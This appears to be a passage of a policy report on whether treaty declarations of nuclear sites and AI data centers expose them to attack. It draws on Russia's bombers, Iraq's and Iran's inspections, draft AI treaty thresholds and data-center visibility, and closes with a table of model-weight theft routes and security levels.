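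The evidence for this second argument is weaker. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that the argument assumes that satellite passes every 24 minutes, combined with surveillance by drones and other aircraft, could track launchers whose crews use deception. A launcher moving at 30 kilometers per hour can travel 12 kilometers between passes, and 16 of the explosions in the table could barely cover the area it could have reached. Satellites alone would therefore not be enough, and the drones would have to survive over a country at war. Ludvik adds that Lieber and Press tested their idea on North Korea's roads and concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to Russia or China. Their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, since current capabilities are secret.

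Ludvik accepts that survivability is generally eroding but expects the great powers to keep their forces survivable if they are willing to pay for it. Lieber and Press largely agree about wealthy countries, and in their own brief they call finding mobile forces a "major challenge." They and Ludvik disagree mostly about how far survivability has eroded. On the published evidence, the case for erosion is strong for silos, plausible for mobile missiles in small countries and unproven for Russian mobile missiles or modern submarines.

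Another reply, from some analysts whom *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls optimists, is that an arsenal has a large deterrent effect even if most of it would not survive an attack. An attack that destroyed 99% of 400 missiles would leave four, and few governments would accept the loss of four cities to win a war. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear arsenals in several crises but have never carried one out. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a period when such strikes were harder to carry out.

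Lieber and Press also warn that arms control treaties reduce redundancy by cutting the number of weapons, and therefore targets, while improvements in accuracy and sensors weaken hardening and concealment. Their warning concerns the cuts rather than the declarations, since the guidance systems and sensors they describe would threaten a silo with or without a data exchange.

Even so, declaring a fixed site is risky because a rival may later build weapons that can destroy it. The owner of a mobile launcher can respond to better sensors by changing its routes and hiding places, which it never had to declare, but keeping a silo survivable requires building stronger silos, more silos or decoys.

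## Have declared sites been attacked because they were declared?

Nobody has attacked the missile silos that the United States and Russia declared to each other, so evidence on whether declarations lead to attacks has to come from other cases. Some commentators blamed New START for Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025, and both Iraq and Iran came to believe that information given to international inspectors was reaching their enemies. For a declaration to have caused an attack, the attacker must have obtained its contents and learned something new from them. None of the three cases clearly meets both conditions, though one Iranian site comes close.

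### Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with drones it had trucked into Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the number destroyed at about a dozen: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Of these, only the Tu-95MS counted under New START. Russia lost about 13% of its roughly 52 Tu-95MS bombers.

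Within days, a theory spread that the treaty was to blame. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) said that Russia had to leave its bombers in the open so that American satellites could count them. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations," according to Asianet Newsable. If they were right, the treaty's verification rules would have left part of Russia's nuclear force unprotected, which is worse than revealing its location.

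Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, rejected the theory that New START required bombers to be parked in the open in an interview in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'*. Article X's exception for environmental shelters covered hangars, and a country had to display a bomber in the open only when it wanted credit for eliminating it. American practice supports Podvig, since the US Air Force keeps its B-2 bombers, which New START also counted, in hangars. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) adds that a shelter must not hinder the counting of aircraft, a condition that a hangar inspectors could enter would presumably have met.

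The theory may be a distorted memory of the brief open displays under START, which had expired in 2009.

Starchak gives other reasons why Russia had no shelters. Its planners assumed that nobody would attack nuclear bombers, for fear of a nuclear response. The air force also disliked hangars because they slow a takeoff and tie aircraft to the few airfields that have them. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov promised shelters in July 2024, but he did not see a model of one until a few days before the attack. It was a half-open fabric structure that would not have stopped a drone.

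Ukraine was not a party to New START and never received its data. The United States could have shared some of it, but there is no public evidence that it did, and Podvig doubts that Ukraine needed any American intelligence. He thinks "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the planes were there. Ukraine would also have had few bases to consider. Starchak counts about a hundred Russian military airfields, of which only a quarter have a long enough runway and only four were suitable as permanent bases for these bombers.

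The treaty data would also have been out of date. All the confirmed losses were at Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north. According to Starchak, the air force had moved bombers there after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks, the latest in March 2025, on Engels, one of their two usual bases. If so, the bombers moved about two years after Russia stopped sending notices, so even the United States would not have learned of the move through the treaty.

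Ukraine's choice of targets does not closely match the treaty's list. Four of the eleven bombers it destroyed were of a type the treaty did not count. Podvig thinks Ukraine deliberately attacked only aircraft that take part in strikes on its territory and left alone the Tu-160, a nuclear bomber that Russia has reportedly not used against Ukraine. Ukraine says it did attack Tu-160s, though Liang notes that no imagery shows any destroyed. Either way, the bombers' role in the war is enough to explain the attack.

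Russia had meanwhile accidentally exposed more sensitive information, which New START had never required it to disclose. Days before the attack, *Der Spiegel* and the Danish outlet Danwatch reported that Russian contractors had been posting military documents, including blueprints of missile silos and bunkers, on a public procurement website. Liang writes that the journalists drew on two million documents from the site.

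### Iraq's inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, quantity and type of everything it had to give up. A new UN body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declarations together with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

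Iraq's declarations were false. It concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years, until one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected. It had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq did this mainly because it expected the United States to exploit whatever the inspectors learned. Their account relies heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz. Washington was trying to bring Saddam down by supporting his opponents at home, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so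 anyone who questioned its staff about weapons would also learn how it protected him.

Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern alone doesn't show why Iraq obstructed them, because the office that guarded Saddam also hid weapons, and a government with weapons to hide would have blocked the same visits. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence, because he and his officials had no foreign audience to impress. In the recordings, they discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime from within.

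Fear of exploitation probably explains much of Iraq's obstruction, but not necessarily all of it. Coe and Vaynman go further, claiming that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That is harder to accept because, by their own account, Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented it.

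In December 1998, just after weapons inspectors left Iraq, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, officially because it had failed to cooperate. The roughly 100 targets included air defenses, missile plants, and the barracks and headquarters of units that protected the regime. Iraq had not declared those barracks and headquarters as weapons sites, so its declarations would not have led anyone to them. The inspectors' seven years of visits and interviews might have helped American planners find them, but the planners also had satellites, intercepted communications and defectors, and how much each source contributed is not public. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years afterward.

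The harm that Iraq feared came from inspectors' access to its sites. A presidential palace is easy to find from the air, and someone who wants to bomb it needs only its coordinates. A coup plotter needs to know who guards it, how the guards communicate and which rooms the president uses, and learning this requires going inside or talking to the staff. Iraq could also lie on a list, as it did for years, but it had no equally easy defense against inspectors in the building. The Iraqi case is therefore good evidence that inspections can endanger a government, but it provides very little evidence about lists of places.

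The UNSCOM case also shows that an international body does not necessarily keep information from an adversary. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments, including the US government.

### Iran's nuclear plants

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has to declare its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day war that followed. The IAEA lists strikes on nuclear sites at Arak, Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz. The agency knew of all four places but had not always learned of them from Iran. The table gives the history of the three enrichment plants, which raise the concentration of the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs, and of a power plant that the attackers spared.

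| Facility | How outsiders first learned of it | When Iran declared it | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | An exile group named the site in August 2002 | Early 2003 | Struck |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Western intelligence had followed the project for years | September 21, 2009 | Struck |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Apparently from Iran's declaration | June 12, 2025 | Tunnels that may contain it struck |
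| Bushehr power plant | Iran built it openly with Russian help | Long before it began operating | Undamaged |

The United States may have known about Natanz before the exiles spoke. Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that Washington had already briefed the IAEA on the plant's location and purpose.

Fordow is a tunnel site near Qom. Construction there began between 2002 and 2004, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The United States, Britain and France revealed the site publicly four days after Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. A US official quoted by the International Business Times said Iran had learned in the preceding weeks that Western intelligence had discovered the site. Iran seems to have declared Fordow because it knew the site was no longer secret.

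Iran's reasons for keeping the plant secret are disputed. Its letter to the agency, which Arms Control Wonk (2009) reproduces in part, refers to protecting sensitive facilities through "passive defense systems," meaning measures such as concealment and burial. Common Dreams (2009) argues that Iran withheld early information about new plants because it feared an American attack in 2007, and disclosed this one when the danger seemed to have receded. According to Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, US officials pointed out that inspectors at Natanz would easily detect an attempt to make weapons-grade uranium. The officials suspected that Iran therefore wanted a plant that inspectors were not watching.

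On either explanation, declaring Fordow's location added almost no risk, because the governments most likely to attack it, or their allies, already knew where it was. The declaration did bring the plant under regular inspection, so the agency learned more about what was inside. Israel and the United States could have used such details if they obtained them, but they already knew without inspections that Fordow was important.

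Of these cases, the Isfahan enrichment plant comes closest to having been attacked because it was declared. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

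Israel can't have planned a campaign of that size overnight, although the timing looks suspicious. The agency could not have leaked the plant's exact location, because it still does not know where the plant is. An attacker could at most have learned from Iran's notice that another enrichment plant existed in the Isfahan area, which might have made the tunnels a higher priority later in the war. Israel or the United States may also have known of the plant already.

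### Iran's accusations

Iranian officials have made several accusations against the IAEA and its director general, Rafael Grossi. *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (Iran International, 2025) reports a political complaint from Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, who said that Grossi had helped bring about the agency board's censure of Iran and, through it, the strikes. *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports a more serious charge from an adviser to the speaker of parliament, who said that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists.

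The only accusation about a specific site came from Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization. He said that the first nuclear site Israel attacked was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had known about it. If he were right, the attack would meet both conditions for a declaration to have caused it. *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the claim without supporting evidence. The IAEA's published reports had for years mentioned a plant at Isfahan that makes fuel for the Tehran reactor, so if Eslami meant that plant, its existence was already public. Israel also had its own sources in Iran, and in 2018 its agents removed a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran.

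Iran sent the agency a formal protest on the first day of the war, complaining that it had ignored "repeated reminders and warnings." Grossi said publicly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, because of the risk of a radiological accident, and that he had been saying so since before the conflict. His position distances the agency from the strikes but does not address the charge that it leaked information.

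Information can also be stolen from an inspectorate. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had obtained documents, possibly by hacking, and released them to discredit Grossi while the board was considering whether to censure Iran. If those papers came from the agency's systems, other governments could have got in too.

### Inspections after the strikes

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA a day after the ceasefire, by 221 votes to none with one abstention, and the agency's inspectors had left the country by July 4, according to Iran International. A second war began on February 28, 2026. An interim deal with the United States that June was supposed to bring inspectors back (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026), but Tehran refused them access to the damaged facilities the same week (AFP, *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors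 From Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). As of November 2026, those facilities remain closed to inspectors.

Iran now cites the danger of targeting as its reason for not letting inspections resume. In a statement to IAEA members, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it argued that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no "solid guarantee" that the information "would not be used for further attacks." Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

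Keeping inspectors out of Natanz and Fordow may hide how much of the sites is left, though their locations are already known. An attacker that has bombed a tunnel often can't tell from above how much survived. It could use an inspector's report to decide whether to strike again, so letting inspectors in can be more dangerous for the owner after an attack than before.

The most sensitive question is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran has not answered it. The agency's last figure is 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors verified the stock a few days before the war and are supposed to check such material every month. If Iran moved the uranium somewhere its enemies have not found, declaring the new location would add far more risk than declaring Natanz did.

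The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's position "stonewalling" and point out that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran may fear another attack, want to keep the option of building a bomb, or both. As in Iraq, the two motives lead to the same behavior, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart. American threats make the fear more credible but don't rule out the other motive.

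### Attacks on declared and undeclared sites

All three of these states were attacked, but attacks alone can't show whether declaring a site makes an attack on it more likely. That requires a comparison with declared sites that were not attacked and undeclared sites that were. The attackers left Bushehr alone, though it has been open to inspectors throughout. Israel bombed a reactor in 1981 that Iraq had declared to the IAEA, and another in 2007 that Syria had kept secret. Israel seems to have chosen its targets by what it believed they were for, regardless of whether they had been declared.

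States tend to declare large, important facilities because they are hard to hide, and enemies tend to attack them because they are important. Declared sites could therefore be attacked more often than undeclared ones even if no attacker ever read a declaration.

The clearest evidence would be an attacker's planning files, which governments rarely release. Without those, it would help to find a site that was unknown until its owner declared it, was attacked soon afterward, and had been declared precisely enough to guide the attack. The Isfahan plant's declaration was not that precise, and Eslami's fuel plant would qualify only if someone could show that Israel had no other source.

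A state that believes its declarations guided an attack will stop making them, even if it has no proof and the attacker never used them. Iran's parliament voted to shut inspectors out less than two weeks after the bombing began, based on suspicions that Iranian officials have not substantiated.

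## What would an AI treaty have to declare, and how much of it is already visible?

Proposals for an AI treaty differ in how much they would require states and developers to disclose. At a minimum, states would report the location and computing power of each data center. At the other extreme, developers would submit model weights, training data and code in a form that inspectors could test without copying. A similar distinction mattered in Iraq, whose leaders had more to fear from what inspectors would learn inside their buildings than from a list of addresses.

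### How large a site would count?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the lowest threshold. It applies to any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a data center chip introduced in 2022. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a job, so three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals would own that many, but a university department or a start-up easily could.

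The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion) and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a developer who stayed just under the threshold could not do much training in secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a much higher threshold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their proposal covers owners who use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they suggest that a treaty might start at hundreds of thousands. They avoid defining the threshold by today's leading chips because consumers may one day own hardware as powerful as today's industrial chips. Chips in different places count together if one organization controls them, so an owner could not escape the rule by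 splitting a cluster.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would let governments exclude sites with only a few AI chips, but warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Harack and colleagues treat the cutoff as a political choice, because exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement easier to carry out but leaves some AI work outside it.

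An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), described how to detect data centers that exceed an agreed size and training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computation. It left both limits for negotiators to set. The most powerful models of the time had been trained with about 10^25 operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Much of the progress had come from better algorithms rather than more computation. A treaty that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models.

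Scher and colleagues calculate in their draft that 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, and that 1,000 could perform 10^25 in the same time. A treaty meant to cover frontier training would therefore have to list sites with a few thousand chips, even though the companies that train these models own far larger sites. This size threshold will probably keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and they conclude that the minimum cluster size a treaty monitors would have to shrink at the same pace.

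### What would states report, and to whom?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to gather all covered chips into declared facilities and register them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Governments would update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. START was looser, since a party usually had up to five days after moving a missile to report it.

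The final list might be fairly short, because many small sites would disappear. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100s could generally stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into larger, monitored facilities and use them remotely. Compiling the list would probably take longer than 120 days, since under the schedule in the draft's appendix, the smallest covered clusters would not be registered until the second year.

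The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each would hold the other's list, as Washington and Moscow did under START. Other members, such as France or India, would have their registers sent to both governments but would have no right to see everything themselves. The draft tells the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but the body could not withhold those secrets from Washington or Beijing.

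Military and intelligence data centers would have to be on the register too. Foreign inspectors might get less access to them and rely more on automated monitoring, but the owner would still declare where they were. Harack and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle, because a military that considers AI chips crucial to its power will not want a rival to know where all of them are. They add that the locations might help someone plan a cyberattack, even in peacetime. Businesses might mind disclosure much less. The researchers advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors counting chips see nothing else of value.

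Baker and colleagues would have companies and other organizations tell a "verifier," which could be a government agency or an independent body, which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The information about use is much more sensitive because it would include model weights, training data and code. These are a developer's most valuable assets, whereas the address of a data center does not help a competitor build a model. The verifier would therefore test the weights, data and code inside secure computers that release only the results.

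Baker and colleagues consider the same protection optional for lists of sites. In a footnote, they concede that an adversary could use such a list to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. They add that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger.

Scher and colleagues also cite START's exchange of coordinates as a precedent, and they treat disclosing locations as a fairly early concession. In one possible path to their full agreement, the United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration on responsible AI and sharing limited information. In the second of six stages, they would exchange annual confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would give each system's purpose, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities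 of the data centers, but not the weights or algorithms.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required a domestic list of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule applied to clusters in a single data center that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s by the measure Scher and colleagues use, more than 6,000 times their threshold.

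The order also required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report who owned and possessed the weights and what measures protected them, but not where the weights were kept.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to require these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule that would require quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

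The order's thresholds would have become outdated. A data center with 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that triggered a report, could have trained a model of the size Kaplan describes. The order is also a limited precedent for a treaty. It shows that the US government wanted to know the locations of large clusters on its own territory, many of which had been in the news. But the companies that owned them were reporting to the government that protects them, and they might have objected strongly if the list had also gone to Beijing.

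### Why inspectors need an address

Enforcing a limit on AI chips requires an accurate count, and someone has to visit the chips to count them. Suppose factories have delivered a million AI chips to a country, and inspectors find 960,000 at its declared sites. The missing 40,000 would be enough for four clusters of 10,000. If the country had declared only a national total, the inspectors could not have checked it. Serial numbers also matter, because they prevent an owner from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites.

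Harack and colleagues explain why the method can work even though nobody can prove that there are no secret sites. The world's stock of AI chips is finite, so every chip inspectors account for reduces the size of the largest secret project still possible. For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over searching for hidden data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and a project that spread its training over many small sites might never build anything conspicuous.

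The starting total is the weak point. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If that estimate is right, inspectors there would begin with an uncertainty several times larger than the 40,000 missing chips in the example. Secret chip factories would also make the starting total uncertain.

A list of declared sites also makes other evidence more useful. Under START, governments could compare a satellite picture of launchers with the declared number. Baker and colleagues point out that finding a data center does not reveal what it is used for. Under a treaty that bans undeclared clusters, a government that found one would not need to know its use. A whistleblower's photograph of a few racks of chips in an unlisted warehouse could be enough evidence of a violation.

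Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. For suspected undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, with access within 24 hours. But the council that approves them would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two governments would therefore rely more on the declared list, and on their own intelligence to find sites missing from it.

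### Does a treaty need to know where weights are stored?

A treaty that limits training probably wouldn't need to declare where model weights are stored. Inspectors would have to determine whether a group of chips performed more operations than the treaty allows. They can study the chips' power use, their records and the traffic between them, or repeat part of the work on other machines. None of these checks depends on where the developer later saves the weights. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft has no entry for weights.

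For training runs in the monitored range, the draft requires a government to give the technical body copies of the model, including its weights, on request, both during training and at the end. Handing over copies creates another risk of theft, but it doesn't reveal where the developer keeps the others. Declaring a model's location could not replace providing copies, because inspectors can't learn how a model behaves from knowing which building holds it.

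A treaty could also require safety tests before a model goes into wide use. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer runs for its customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes doing this by checking that the tested and deployed models have the same weights and code. The inspectors would need access to the running model, but not a list of where the developer stores it.

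The hardest case is a rule that covers every copy of a model, such as an order to stop using a dangerous model or a requirement to monitor everything it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this difficult because the monitors have to know about every computer that runs the model. Its most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center and to watch that data center closely. A treaty that took this approach would need a list of the sites allowed to hold the model.

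A list of where a model's weights are stored could be complete only if the weights had never leaked or been published. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to demonstrate that nobody has copied a set of data. The weights of a large model fit on a consumer drive, so a government could declare copies at two approved data centers and keep a third in a safe, where satellites and chip inspections would not find it. For models that developers have already published, the list would be useless. Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models. They would not try to stop people from running published weights, but they would limit how much further training anyone may do on them.

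A stored copy of a model's weights is harmless until someone loads it onto chips. If inspectors can account for all the large clusters, they can prevent most large-scale use of a hidden copy without knowing where it is. Baker and colleagues mention a more ambitious version, in which the developer encrypts the weights so that only chips with built-in monitoring can decrypt them. A stolen or hidden copy then wouldn't run on other hardware, and its location would hardly matter for the treaty. Current chips are probably not secure enough to guarantee this against a capable state.

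Small-scale use would remain a problem, because a few chips may be enough to run a dangerous model for a few people. A list of storage sites would not solve this, since a government that wanted to cheat would leave the relevant copy off the list. The strongest case is therefore for declaring only the approved sites for model weights that the developer has never released, under a treaty that limits where the model may run. Listing backups as well would help thieves find them and give inspectors very little they could check.

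### What outsiders can already see

Large data centers are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the site must remove.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses this fact in a public database of the largest AI data centers, which it launched in November 2025. Its researchers learn of sites from news reports and company announcements, then look at satellite images and permits. They count and measure the cooling equipment in the images, including the fans, and estimate how much heat it can remove. They use that to estimate the site's power, and then its computing capacity.

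Epoch warns that an estimate from cooling equipment alone can be wrong by as much as a factor of two in either direction, so it also uses permits and company statements where it can. A site that appeared to hold 100,000 chips might hold as few as 50,000 or as many as 200,000. Such an estimate is accurate enough for choosing which sites to visit but much too rough for enforcing a limit.

At its launch, the database covered roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The small research team behind it had not yet documented the other 85%, which was not necessarily hidden. A government with its own satellites and intelligence services should be able to find considerably more.

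Local permit records and aerial photographs can be just as informative. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines to power its Colossus data center. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines at the site, and thermal images indicated that 33 were running.

China publishes less about its sites than the United States does, and Epoch's separate list of AI supercomputers anonymizes many of its Chinese entries. If foreign governments also know less about Chinese sites than about American ones, identical declarations would reveal more about China's. Beijing could reasonably see a formally equal exchange as a one-sided concession.

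Data centers quickly become less visible as they get smaller. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of training times and detection methods, along with the power the chips alone would need. The training times assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed, and the times for 10^26 operations extend the same calculation.

| Size in H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Value of satellites and power data to a foreign government |
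|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Both very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Both very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Satellites somewhat useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Neither |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Neither |

The table suggests that a treaty would have to list more than what is already visible. A site with 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit on training in 12 days, yet satellites might not identify it. Governments would have to look for such sites through sales records, smuggling investigations and whistleblowers. These methods can show that chips exist and who bought them, but they may not show where the chips are housed.

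### Sites built to be hidden

Scher and colleagues are confident that the largest sites can't stay secret. They argue that a hidden data center with hundreds of thousands of chips would need power lines like those of an aluminum smelter, which are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would show up too. They think inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody had turned one into a data center, which suggests that satellites are better for finding large users of electricity than for identifying what they are. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is hard to mask, but they note that an owner could evade detection by building underground or hiding the cooling.

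Baker and colleagues are less confident in satellite images and public information. They class both as supplements to verification because a determined state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Such a project would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it. They therefore expect whistleblowers and intelligence services to be more reliable than satellite images.

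These views conflict less than they seem to. Most existing data centers belong to companies that had no reason to hide them and often advertised them to investors. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government sites probably do not exist yet, but that governments may start building them once they see AI as decisive for their security. Western intelligence followed the Fordow project for years, so digging a tunnel does not guarantee secrecy. But Fordow is weak evidence about how often concealment fails, because nobody can count the tunnels that intelligence services have missed.

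Outsiders can know where a data center is without knowing what it contains or how it is used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so even people who know where Anthropic's chips are have misjudged what the company did with them. Satellite images also show little of a building's interior. The draft's register would add some of this information, because it includes the equipment that connects the chips, and inspectors would see much more. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

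The last table shows how a treaty would use each kind of information, how much of it a rival can already see, and what a declaration would add. The visibility entries are broad judgments based on the evidence above, and they apply to a rival with its own satellites.

| Item | Use in a treaty | Present visibility | What declaration would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Sending inspectors; telling declared sites from undeclared ones | High above about 10,000 chips, doubtful around 1,000, low below 100 | Almost nothing for famous sites; the complete address of a small or hidden one |
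| Chip count | Checking national totals and limits | Rough estimates for large sites, which can be off by a factor of two | An exact number, with chip types and serial numbers |
| Power supply | Cross-checking the number of chips and how heavily they run | High for large sites, from power lines, turbines and permits | Little for large sites, unless the treaty also required details of backup supplies |
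| Internal layout | Ruling out hidden rooms and undeclared connections | Low, apart from the building's outline and its outdoor equipment | A great deal, mostly through inspections and building plans |
| Weight storage | None for a limit on training; a list of approved sites for a rule on every copy | Very low | New information for a thief, which inspectors could not confirm was complete |

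## Would a declared location make model weights easier to steal?

How much a list of sites would help a thief depends on the method of theft. More than half of the known ways to steal model weights start from a computer network, where a building's address is of little use. Most of the others depend on getting close to the machines or to people who can reach them.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), provides the standard classification of ways to steal weights. It draws partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 routes in nine categories. Attackers have already used most of the routes against real systems. The table combines RAND's categories into four groups to show roughly which routes require the thief to know where the weights are, a distinction RAND did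 not use to sort them.

| Kind of theft | Routes in RAND's list | What the thief has to know | What a declared address adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | 20, including software flaws, stolen passwords and attacks through the model itself | The owner's network and who has accounts on it | Almost nothing |
| Insiders | 5, including bribery, extortion and placing an agent on the staff | Who can reach the weights | Where some of those people work |
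| Compromised suppliers | 3, covering equipment and services, outside software, and vendors with inside information | Who supplies the owner, and sometimes which delivery goes where | The destination of a delivery |
| Access to or near the building | 10, including break-ins, wiretaps and picking up signals from equipment | Usually the exact building | The starting point for the operation |

The groups overlap. Stealing a laptop from an employee's home is a form of physical access, but the thief would not need to know where the data center is. The numbers also count types of attack, not how often each type succeeds.

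RAND also defined five security levels (SLs), according to the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One thing RAND expects at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic control over who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, in guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A program to detect disloyal employees |
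| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would give its list of declared sites to the kind of attacker that SL5 is meant to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

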